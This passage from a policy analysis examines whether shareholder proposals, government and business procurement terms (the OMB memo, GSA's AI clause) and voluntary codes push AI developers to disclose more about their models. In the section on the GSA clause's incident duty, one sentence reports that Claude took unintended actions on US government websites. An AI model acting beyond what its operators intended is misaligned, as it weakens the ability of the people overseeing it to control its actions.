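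Filers may get more by withdrawing a proposal than by losing a vote on it. In an unusually clear case, SHARE withdrew one at the health insurer UnitedHealth in March 2024, after the company promised to report on its ethical guidelines, limits and complaints procedures for AI. Two months later, UnitedHealth published a sustainability report with a section on AI. According to Cavé and colleagues, the section covered the company's uses of AI, its governance and principles, and an independent assessment of its AI programme. MoneySense's *Shareholders push for ethical AI use at Canada's biggest companies* reports that SHARE also persuaded a large Canadian software company, which SHARE would not name, to add AI oversight to its board's charter and disclose more about its use of AI.

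These deals depend on the threat of a vote. Cavé and colleagues think UnitedHealth, like Comcast and Disney, may have settled because it expected many shareholders to vote for the proposal. Support for AI proposals has fallen, so companies now have less to fear from a vote.

### Evidence from climate disclosure

The best evidence that shareholder proposals increase disclosure even when they lose the vote comes from research on climate risk. Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021), in *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*, studied 265 large US companies in the S&P 500 that had each received at least one proposal on a social or environmental subject. The study covered 2010 to 2016, when US law did not specifically require companies to disclose climate risks.

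CDP, a London nonprofit, sends large companies a questionnaire every year. It asked about three kinds of climate risk: regulation, physical damage such as flooding, and everything else, such as changes in what consumers want. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 3 by how many of these it disclosed, and the average was 2.2. They compared each company's score in the year after it received environmental proposals with its score in other years, allowing for the general trend and for changes in size, profits and debt.

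Each additional proposal was followed by a rise of about 0.1 in the score, or 4.6% of the average, so ten proposals were followed by roughly one more kind of risk disclosed. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The exact p-value deserves little weight because the uncertainty calculation groups the companies into only about ten broad industrial divisions.

Shareholders may target companies that were about to disclose more anyway. To deal with this, Flammer and colleagues looked at campaigns in which one shareholder sent the same environmental proposal to at least five companies in a season. These shareholders are less likely to have picked a company because something was changing inside it. The effect measured this way was larger, at 0.35, or about 16% of the average. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation, although campaigners don't choose their targets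 at random either.

Proposals from institutional investors had a clear effect, which was largest when the institutions had long investment horizons. The estimated effect of proposals from unions, religious groups and individuals was about half as large as for institutions and could have been zero. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.498), so the study does not show that a union's proposal works less well than a fund's.

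For the finding to carry over to AI, several other things would have to be similar:

- **The cost of answering.** A company that admits its warehouses may flood gives little away to rivals. A developer that describes its training data may give away a good deal.
- **A standard form.** CDP asked every company the same questions each year, so a manager who wanted to satisfy shareholders had an obvious place to do it. The nearest equivalents for AI are the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index, and several developers have declined to answer one or the other.
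- **Managers' ignorance.** Flammer and colleagues suggest that proposals work partly by drawing managers' attention to a risk they had neglected. Frontier developers already employ people to study the risks of AI.
- **Control.** Most companies in the S&P 500 have no founder who can outvote everyone else.
- **The request.** Climate proposals were about climate risk, whereas AI proposals have hardly asked about frontier safety at all.

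The first and last conditions look weakest. The effect might hold for safety policies, which are easy to publish, but would probably be smaller for methods information. Even the full effect would be modest, since a 4.6% rise in the transparency index's 2025 average of 40 is less than two points. The score also counts whether a company disclosed a kind of risk, not how much a reader could learn from the disclosure.

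Flammer and colleagues also found that the share prices of companies that disclosed after a proposal rose by about 1% more than expected in the 21 days around publication. They caution that disclosure may not have caused the rise, since companies with good news may have been more likely to disclose.

### Apple, Netflix and Microsoft after their votes

Apple's shareholders rejected the AFL-CIO's proposal, but at the same meeting chief executive Tim Cook said the company would disclose more about its plans for generative AI later that year, according to ChannelNews' *Apple Shareholders Reject AI-Disclosure Proposal*. Apple did so in June 2024, when it announced a set of features called Apple Intelligence and published four principles for responsible AI. In July it published a technical report with details of the models' training data and safety testing.

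Apple published more information about its methods than the AFL-CIO had requested, but probably not because of the vote. It was launching a product and wanted customers and researchers to take its models seriously. The principles and the technical report also left out the use of AI in managing staff, one of the subjects the union had raised.

Netflix published guidance on generative AI in August 2025, 14 months after its vote. In it, Netflix told the companies that make its programmes to consult it before using AI and to get approval for sensitive uses, such as altering a performer's likeness. The guidance partly met the AFL-CIO's request for ethical guidelines, but not its request about the board's role. Netflix also had other reasons to write it. The 2023 Hollywood strikes had produced contracts with rules on AI, and producers needed to know what they could do.

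Microsoft's first Responsible AI Transparency Report, published in May 2024, is better explained by the company's voluntary commitments to the White House than by shareholder pressure. The report was part of those commitments, which Microsoft made in July 2023, five months before 21% of votes supported the misinformation proposal in December. Open MIC, which took part in the campaign, acknowledges that Microsoft did not present the report as a response to the proposal, although the timing makes this look like the strongest case of a company responding to one. Shareholders may still have influenced what went into the report.

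Majority support can have a more direct result. Arjuna had earlier backed a successful proposal at Microsoft on sexual harassment and gender discrimination, and the company then commissioned and released a report on its policies, according to GeekWire. No AI proposal has won majority support at a large developer.

### Amazon's pause on police sales

In 2019, Amazon shareholders began voting on proposals about Rekognition, the facial recognition software that the company sold to police forces. On 10 June 2020, two weeks after shareholders had voted again, Amazon announced that it would stop police from using the software for a year. It later extended the pause indefinitely.

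The timing is equally consistent with the vote and with the protests over George Floyd's murder, which began in the same week as the meeting. IBM announced on 8 June that it was leaving the facial recognition business, and Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to police until a national law governed it. Three announcements in four days, including Amazon's, suggest a shared cause, and the protests were the obvious one. Amazon said it wanted to give Congress time to pass suitable rules. The votes, along with years of criticism from civil liberties groups, may have made Amazon's decision easier by putting the issue before the board early.

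The pause was also a change in sales policy rather than a disclosure. Harrington Investments filed the same proposal every year from 2019 to 2024, asking for an independent report on the human rights risks of the software, so Amazon had probably not provided one by then. Amazon's case suggests that a company under intense pressure may find it easier to stop selling a product than to publish an assessment of it.

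### The MÉDAC campaign in Canada

The Quebec shareholder group MÉDAC instead asked companies to sign the Canadian government's September 2023 code on advanced generative AI. Signatories promise to reduce risks, test their systems by attacking them and keep track of harms. MÉDAC sent its proposal to 14 companies, including the largest banks, the discount retailer Dollarama and the telecoms company BCE.

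Nine of the proposals went to a vote and failed, with support between 3.68% and 17.4%, MoneySense reports. MÉDAC withdrew at least five others after talks. Many of the banks told MÉDAC they would sign soon, but only CIBC had done so when the article appeared. PRI's *Advanced Generative AI Systems and Code of Conduct* says MÉDAC had withdrawn its proposal at CIBC, so the signature may be a direct result of the campaign. One signature from 14 requests is a low return, though some of the other banks may have signed later.

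Several companies replied that the code was meant for businesses that develop AI. MÉDAC's director general, Willie Gagnon, pointed out that some signatories don't develop AI. The companies still had a point, because a bank that buys a chatbot can't do most of the testing that matters. MÉDAC's supporting statement for its CIBC proposal also cited a warning by AI industry leaders about the risk of human extinction, and a Canadian bank is not well placed to reduce that risk.

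MÉDAC later made the request easier to accept. Its first proposal at Power Corporation, a holding company, had won only 1.80% of the vote, according to PRI's *Advanced generative AI systems and code of conduct*. Its new proposal let the company adopt an equivalent policy that was "public and verifiable" instead of signing the code. MÉDAC withdrew this proposal after discussions with the company, according to PRI's *AI AND CODE OF CONDUCT at Power Corporation of Canada* and BetaKit. The alternative was better suited to disclosure, because a company can sign a code without showing whether it follows it.

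### Whether the companies had already disclosed enough

Boards usually oppose these requests by arguing that the company already discloses enough and that disclosing more would help its competitors. Cavé and colleagues found both arguments across the proposals they reviewed.

Apple's claim to have dealt with the issue looks weak. In its letter asking the SEC's staff to let it exclude the AFL-CIO's proposal, it answered the concerns about bias and job losses by citing its Business Conduct Policy and a 2020 human rights policy, which apply whether or not a product uses AI. Apple also listed operations that the requested report might have to cover, such as supply chains and financial planning, but said in a footnote that readers should not infer that it used AI in any of them. Shareholders could not have learned from these documents where Apple used AI, which was the main thing the AFL-CIO had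 asked.

The claim was more plausible at Microsoft in 2023, and both main proxy advisers accepted it. But the company's report the following May gave investors new information. NewsGuard had tested Microsoft's image generator, Designer, and found that it produced harmful content in 12% of test scenarios. After Microsoft changed the safety settings, the figure fell to 3.6%. The misinformation proposal had requested this kind of measurement, and Open MIC praised it.

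Most of the report was less specific. Microsoft disclosed that employees had flagged more than 300 potentially harmful uses of its products in 2023, but Open MIC complained that it did not say how many of these concerns its leaders upheld. Microsoft also counted 30 tools for responsible AI without explaining what they did, and gave no figures for how often users got around its safeguards.

Alphabet's board could point to its risk and compliance committee when it opposed SHARE's proposal. SHARE (2026) replied that the board had removed civil and human rights from committee duties in October 2025, and that Meta, Microsoft and Cisco had all made a board committee responsible for AI. Committee charters are public, so investors could compare the two accounts, and few sided with SHARE.

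The argument that disclosure would help competitors is hard to reconcile with the proposals' wording. Board Agenda reports that Netflix's board warned the requested report could reveal "competitively harmful information", but the AFL-CIO's proposal let the company omit anything proprietary. The misinformation and data proposals had similar exemptions, so companies could have complied without giving rivals anything useful.

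The exemption also weakens the proposals, because the company decides what is proprietary. It could let a company withhold most of the information requested about training data. The claim that companies already disclose enough is least convincing for training data, since Wan and colleagues found it among the subjects on which developers disclosed least. The worry about rivals is also most reasonable there.

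Results for safeguards are different, because knowing that the safeguards on Microsoft's image generator once failed 12% of the time wouldn't help a rival build a better generator. Open MIC argues that Microsoft published the riskier information, since describing how it finds and handles attempts to defeat its safeguards may help an attacker more than a failure rate would. The failure rate would also have been more informative for investors.

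## Disclosure as a condition of government and business purchases

A procurement condition is a term that a buyer sets for doing business. A government or company buying from an AI developer can make the purchase conditional on disclosure of specific information, such as how often the developer's safeguards fail. The buyer can't order the developer to disclose anything, but it can refuse to buy. Shareholders can also ask for this information and vote on the request, but they then have to wait for an answer, while a customer can ask for it before paying.

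### When a buyer has leverage

Suppose a developer expects to make $100 million from a contract and thinks that disclosing the test results the buyer wants would cost it $60 million in lawsuits, lost secrets and staff time. It will disclose them. But if the buyer's own rules exempt half of its purchases from the condition, the developer can make $50 million without disclosing anything. Disclosure would then bring in only another $50 million, less than the $60 million it would cost, so the developer will refuse. It will also refuse if it is short of chips and another customer, who doesn't require disclosure, would bring in $90 million for the same computing capacity.

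A disclosure condition therefore works best when the contract is large compared with the harm to the developer from disclosing, the condition covers nearly all purchases, and no competing buyer accepts less disclosure.

Few contracts are large enough to matter much to a frontier developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $200 million about every 26 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered civilian agencies a year of their chatbots for $1.

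Developers still have reasons to want the government as a customer. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main catalogue, the Multiple Award Schedule. State and local governments can also buy from it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. One set of federal terms can therefore reach many buyers. Federal approval probably also reassures banks and hospitals.

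### The White House budget office's memo

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets the broadest federal condition. Russell Vought issued the memo, M-26-04, as director of the White House Office of Management and Budget. It tells agencies what to request when they buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

The memo carries out President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", under which the models that agencies buy must be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must get enough information from a vendor to judge whether its model qualifies. They must request at least:

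- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card
- user resources, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

An agency that thinks it needs more information can ask for items from a longer list. It can ask what the developer did in training to make answers factual and what kinds of output the filters block. It can ask for the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), especially the part on incomplete or disputed evidence. It can also ask how the developer uses red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to look for bias, and request the methods and results of its bias tests.

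Agencies can ask what training took place outside the United States, and what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. Read literally, the second item includes California's rules as well as the EU's. The remaining items on the list cover controls that customers can adjust, tools for comparing models, features that show the sources of an answer, and anything a reseller has added to someone else's model.

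Vought tells agencies to avoid, "where practicable", requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, but he does not forbid it outright.

Vought is also lenient with resellers. Agencies often buy AI from software firms that build on another company's model. He accepts that what such a firm can provide depends on how willing the developer is to help, and agencies may take this into account when they apply the memo. This is realistic, but it lets a developer that sells through resellers disclose less than one that sells directly.

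The memo applied immediately to new purchases. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Where practicable, they should also amend existing contracts before extending them. The memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply its terms to them. Agencies do not have to apply the terms to models they get under a free open-source licence.

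### Safety information as a by-product

A developer could answer every item on both lists without disclosing whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. The red teaming Vought mentions tests for bias, and neither list includes safety incidents. The exemption for national security systems also excludes many of the uses where a failure would do the most harm.

The memo's minimum list includes the model or system card, which normally describes risks and safeguards. Requesting it yields little new information from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which already publish such cards and must now disclose much of the content under California's SB 53. The request matters more for smaller vendors that SB 53 doesn't cover and that have never written a card. But the memo doesn't prescribe what a card must contain, so a vendor can comply with one that has little detail.

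The longer list is more useful for methods information because it covers system prompts, post-training choices and the procedures behind bias tests, which developers often keep private. The memo's question about blocked outputs is the one most closely related to safety, because a full answer would show whether a developer filters requests about weapons or hacking. But Vought wants extra requests to focus on matters directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality, so an agency that asked mainly about weapons would be interpreting its instructions loosely.

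A footnote in the memo lets agencies use the documents more broadly to compare offers if they say so when they invite bids. An agency could therefore announce that it will give points for well-documented tests of dangerous capabilities, and vendors would compete on them.

The memo may do more to make disclosures accurate than to increase their number. It directs agencies to describe the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. According to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026), this wording could expose a vendor to liability under the False Claims Act, with triple damages and a penalty for every non-compliant invoice. The Act gives federal buyers a way to punish false statements that readers of a public system card largely lack.

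### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA wrote standard terms for federal AI contracts in clause 552.239-7001. It published a draft on 6 March 2026, a revision on 17 June and the final text on 28 September.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required much more than the budget office's minimum. On request, a vendor would have had to provide existing documents on how its system makes decisions, its system card, its methods of testing for bias, and its known biases and limitations. It would also have had to provide any other information the government needed to evaluate the system's performance and risks. An official concerned about safety could have used that last requirement to request almost any test result that was already documented.

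The draft would also have given the government information not found in any document. Systems that reason or search in several steps would have had to show a summary of those steps, including why they passed a question to one model rather than another. The government would have been able to run its own automated tests, including safety tests, at any time. Vendors would have had seven days to report any change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails and to explain what changed, why, and how they had evaluated it.

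The June draft kept a duty to provide documents on request, but contractors did not have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The exception for weights probably changed little, because the March draft had asked only for existing commercial documentation, which nobody would expect to include weights. The exception for trade secrets matters more, because it would have let developers withhold most methods information, such as the data mix or the computing budget.

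The June version also gave vendors more time for some disclosures. They would have had 120 days from the start of work to list the models they used, unless the contract set another date, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The March version allowed 30 days from the award. Comparisons by Crowell & Moring and in Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) show that the duties also covered fewer contracts and fewer events with each version.

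| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any that supply AI to the government or use it in the work | Those in which a language model processes government data | Those in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Changes to disclose | Any made for non-federal or commercial rules | Any made for non-federal rules | Any made for a foreign government |
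| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Incidents affecting any contractor that handles government data | Incidents affecting the model that may affect government data |
| Political neutrality | Required, with diversity, equity and inclusion named as a dogma | Required, with no dogma named | Replaced by reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |

### What industry objected to

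GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. The most persuasive objection was that the clause put duties on companies that lacked the information. Mondaq's article on the March draft gives the example of a 200-employee firm that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have been responsible for its model supplier's compliance with every provision, although it buys the model under a standard online agreement it can't negotiate.

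The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, makes the same point in its *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026). Government contractors normally pass terms down to the subcontractors they hire. Under the draft clause, they would have to pass terms up to a developer that is much larger and often has no part in the contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, another group of federal vendors, told GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that its members could not compel the disclosure of intermediate steps that the draft required.

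If these groups are right, the federal government's buying power often reaches the reseller but not the developer. The BSA concluded that the clause should apply only to the companies that develop the models, which would have helped disclosure. But it also wanted GSA to weaken the duties by requiring documents only where they were commercially available or reasonably known to the contractor, and by removing the question about changes made for other governments. It argued that global companies design one product to satisfy many laws, so they can't say which feature exists because of which law.

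The BSA also objected to the government's right to test models against benchmarks it doesn't have to reveal, since vendors can't build to a standard they haven't seen. That objection is fair if vendors are penalized for failing. But an undisclosed test has an advantage for finding out how a model behaves, because the developer can't train the model on the questions.

Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the clause, and Nvidia warned that it would exclude open models, whose publishers may have no relationship with the government, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Companies also said they might sell to agencies outside GSA's contracts. This threat was believable because agencies can buy AI in other ways, and it shows why a condition is weaker when agencies can buy without it. Congress may have opened another route through a provision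 in the 2026 defence budget law. The BSA notes that the provision will limit which clauses contractors must pass on to commercial subcontractors in Pentagon purchases, including those made through GSA.

### What vendors must disclose now

GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, so it works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that a public comment period will come before any formal rule. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect for new GSA solicitations on 19 October 2026, and GSA scheduled a revision for 6 November to add it to its catalogue contracts.

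Vendors must still tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails, which is the most valuable term for safety. California's SB 53 requires reports when a developer releases a new model, but a developer can loosen a safeguard between releases, and outsiders might not notice for months.

The duty to report incidents is much less useful. It covers threats to government data, such as a leak, but hardly covers a model that misbehaves elsewhere. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on US government websites. The duty probably would not have applied to them, because they happened in the company's own tests and work rather than under a federal contract.

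Vendors must also provide a summary of the steps that a system records as it works, but not an account of the model's internal reasoning, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Contractors that use someone else's model depend on its developer for information about changes and incidents, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If the developer doesn't tell them that it has weakened a safeguard, they can't report it. The final clause requires them only to make their best efforts to vet such suppliers.

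One provision rewards developers for publishing their methods. Contractors don't have to extend the clause's rules on foreign control to a model whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all public. FedScoop notes that this exception doesn't cover models for which only the weights are public. Frontier developers are unlikely to publish their training data for such a small benefit, but a company choosing between two open models might prefer an exempt one because it involves less paperwork.

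### The government's break with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, designated the company a supply chain risk and removed it from the GSA catalogue.

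A buyer's strongest sanction is to refuse to buy anything from a company, and the government used it against Anthropic to get permission to use a model as it liked. The dispute was not about what Anthropic had disclosed, and the company's relative openness about risks evidently did not protect it. Other developers watching the dispute would have learned that the government cared more about their usage policies than their system cards.

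The case also suggests that federal sales matter little to a frontier developer compared with its other business. Anthropic gave up every federal customer at once, and by November it was worth about $2 trillion. This doesn't prove that a developer would also refuse a demand for documents, because Anthropic was defending limits it regarded as matters of principle and might have handed over a test report without much argument. But a developer that would lose a trade secret by disclosing knows that it could survive losing the contract.

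A supply chain designation also goes further than refusing to buy, because it can discourage other government contractors from using the product. The government is then acting more like a regulator, so the episode is weaker evidence of what buying power alone can achieve.

GSA published its March draft soon after the break, and Mondaq's article on the draft describes it as making the Pentagon's demand a standard term for every vendor. The draft gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. It would also have required vendors to report a weakened guardrail within a week. This version of the clause would therefore have required the most disclosure about safeguards while prohibiting some of them.

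Industry resisted both the documentation duties and the licence, and GSA scaled back both. The June draft limited the licence to the work defined in each contract. Someone who wants more disclosure may regret the cuts to the documentation duties but still welcome the narrower licence.

A different administration could use the same procurement process to ask for tests of dangerous capabilities. It would need only a new memo and contract clause, which it could write much faster than Congress passes a law, but the next administration could remove them just as quickly.

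### Business customers

Private companies buy far more AI than the government does, and they have their own reasons to ask developers questions. A bank that uses a model to answer customers is responsible for the answers. Wan and colleagues found in the 2025 transparency index that companies selling mainly to businesses were more transparent than the rest, especially about how they built their models. The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all sell mainly to businesses.

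We would expect this pattern if customers were getting developers to disclose, but it could have other explanations. The index covered only 13 developers, so a few companies determine the result. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also don't compete at the frontier, so they may disclose more because they have less to lose. Or they may disclose as a form of advertising, to stand out from better-known competitors, without any customer having asked them to.

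Customers' questions alone do not seem to be enough to make developers publish, since some developers with many business customers disclose very little. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, yet it earned hardly any of the points for training resources. Mistral also sells largely to companies and governments, and it scored near the bottom. AI21 Labs kept its business customers but stopped disclosing its training computation.

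Business customers may also want legal protection rather than information. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise to protect many of their business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. A company worried that a model was trained on pirated books can accept that promise without ever seeing a list of sources. This may well be better for the customer, which could do little with the list, but it is worse for the public because the developer covers the legal risk instead of disclosing its sources.

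Better evidence would come from a case where one developer began to publish something after its customers asked for it, while a similar developer with different customers did not. This comparison would be difficult because companies rarely publish their purchasing questionnaires. The finding is a good reason to think that customers help get developers to disclose more, particularly mid-sized developers that depend on them, but it is weak evidence that customers could get a frontier developer to disclose training secrets.

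### Standard questions in San José and Europe

A single city has almost no leverage over a large developer, but many cities asking the same questions have more. San José, California, leads the GovAI Coalition, a group of hundreds of public agencies that share documents for buying AI. One is the AI FactSheet, a form in which a vendor describes an AI system's training data, test data, performance, known bias and the conditions in which it works badly.

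A shared form makes answering less work, since a vendor can fill it in once and send it to every buyer. It also makes it harder for a vendor to avoid the questions by selling to a neighboring city instead. The form suits finished products such as translation or traffic software. For example, a city could learn from it whether a translation tool is unreliable in Vietnamese. It was not designed to find out whether the underlying model can write malware, and a small vendor often couldn't answer that question.

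In Europe, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes model contract clauses for AI, which it updated in March 2025. A full version covers systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, and a lighter one covers other systems. The full version requires the supplier to provide technical documentation, manage risks, keep records and submit to audits. Public bodies can choose whether to use it.

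The full version of the clauses closely follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in the summer of 2026. Until those requirements apply, a city that puts the clauses in its contract can obtain documents that no law yet makes the supplier produce. This is one of the clearer cases in which a buyer can get disclosure that regulation doesn't provide, although the information is more about the product the city is buying than the general-purpose model inside it.

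### Documents that stay with the buyer

The main objection to relying on buyers is that the public may never see the information developers give them. Under GSA's March draft, government officials could not disclose a contractor's confidential documents unless the law specifically required it. A private company has even less reason to share a supplier's documents, and its contract may forbid it.

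Private disclosure still has some value. An agency that reads a worrying test result can refuse the model or restrict its use. A developer may also give one buyer confidential information that it wouldn't publish. But researchers can't check privately disclosed results and other customers can't act on them, so nobody else can catch a problem that the buyer misunderstands or ignores.

The most direct remedy is a publication clause, in which the vendor agrees either to let the buyer publish what it receives or to publish it itself before the contract begins. This would be easy to get for the budget office's minimum documents, most of which are of a kind that vendors already publish. For anything more sensitive, the buyer would need more leverage. In the earlier example, disclosing the test results cost the developer $60 million. If $50 million of that comes from lawsuits and competition that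 would follow only from publication, a $20 million contract is enough to get the results privately but far too small to get them published. A buyer could compromise by allowing justified redactions, as SB 53 does.

Public registers need less cooperation from the vendor, because the buyer writes the entry. San José publishes a list of the AI systems it uses. In the UK, central government departments have had to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since 2024, under a standard that covers the model, the data, the supplier and the risks. Compliance began slowly, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the register held only 33 records in January 2025, about a year after the duty began. Registers also mainly show how agencies use systems, and an entry can't include how the supplier tested the model unless the supplier has told the agency.

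Anyone can file a freedom-of-information request for the documents themselves, but US agencies may withhold much of what requesters would want as trade secrets or confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when a company actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A contract clause like the one in GSA's March draft provides that assurance. Requests are therefore more likely to produce the agency's own papers, such as its questions to the vendor or its reasons for choosing a model, which may show that the agency never asked about safety.

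The government could avoid most of these obstacles by publishing the results of its own tests. The final GSA clause lets the government assess a vendor's model for bias, truthfulness and safety. The March draft treated the benchmarks, test data and methods as the government's property, and it promised confidentiality only for what the contractor had provided. Under those terms, GSA could have published a model's safety scores without asking the vendor, while keeping the test questions secret.

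## Voluntary codes and commitments

A voluntary code is a set of published commitments that companies choose to sign and that no law enforces. A buyer can withhold payment from a developer that breaks a promise to disclose, but a company that breaks a voluntary code usually faces nothing worse than people noticing. How well a code works therefore depends on how easily outsiders can check whether companies are following it.

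### What makes a commitment checkable

A checkable commitment names who will act, defines what they will do, sets a date and leaves a trace that the public can see.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. Anyone could then check whether a company had published the document by looking on its website. The promise was less specific about what a framework had to contain, so a few vague pages might have counted.

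A promise that companies made to the White House in 2023 is much harder to check. They committed "generally" to goals including empowering their safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. The promise has no date and doesn't specify what would fulfill it. When Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to score it in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups. They also noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation, so another scorer could reasonably have withheld the point.

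### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangers, share information about risks with governments and each other, guard their model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people identify AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and safety tests, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

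Only the promise of public reporting obliged the companies to publish anything, and the White House set up no way of monitoring the rest.

Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched for evidence published by each of the 16 companies by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed 75.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

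OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%), but it had signed a year later than the others. The average score was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

Companies that keep their training details secret did much better in this study than in the transparency index. OpenAI trailed IBM by 49 to 64 in the 2024 index but led by 83 to 53 here. The commitments mostly concern safety information, and none of the 30 indicators covers training data or computing power, so the public would have learned little about how developers make their models even if every company had complied fully.

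Some points were easy to earn. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically got all four points for labeling AI-generated audio and images, as many as Apple earned in total. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none earned all three points. A company may have good reason to keep quiet about its defenses, so a zero may only reflect discretion. But each point was earned by at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

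Companies also scored badly on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4%, and eight scored zero. A reward works only if the people who might claim it know about it, so a company that has published nothing about one probably doesn't offer one.

The study's main limit is that it uses only public evidence, so a company could have kept all its private promises and still scored badly. A high score also doesn't prove that the commitments changed anything, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing a code, explaining what they did about each commitment and whether they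 had changed their behavior.

### What later codes ask companies to publish

Companies that join the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework or the EU code for general-purpose AI agree to put more in writing, but how much of it the public can read varies among the three.

| Code | What companies should publish | What only officials receive | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A safety framework and an account of how they follow it | Details too sensitive to publish | Apple and DeepSeek, among others |
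| G7 reporting framework, 2025 | Answers to a questionnaire | Nothing | Meta and xAI, in the first round |
| EU code, 2025 | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Full frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents | Meta; xAI signed one of the three chapters |

Four more companies joined the original 16 after the Seoul summit. About a dozen of the 20 had published a framework by around the February 2025 deadline, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Samsung were among those that had not. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it. Companies kept this promise better than most of the White House commitments, and compliance is much easier to check because the promise had a deadline and required them to publish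 something.

The companies also promised in Seoul to be open about how they put their frameworks into practice, but they set no deadline and allowed themselves to withhold sensitive commercial information. When critics accused Google of breaking its word over the late Gemini model card, Google could answer that it was keeping its commitments, because they set no deadline for model cards.

The G7 framework is a questionnaire based on the 11 actions in the group's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD runs it and posts the answers online. The first round, published in April 2025, has answers from about 20 organizations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They all answered the same questions, such as how they identify risks and secure their systems, so readers can compare their answers. But the questions are open-ended and the OECD doesn't audit the answers,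 so a company can respond with a general description of its good practices.

Signatories to the EU code commit to disclosing by far the most detail, but mostly to officials. A signatory with one of the most capable models sends the EU's AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each such model. It publishes summaries only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. Signatories also fill in a form about how they trained the model, including the data, computing power and energy used. The AI Office can request the form, and companies that build on the model receive part of it. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing it.

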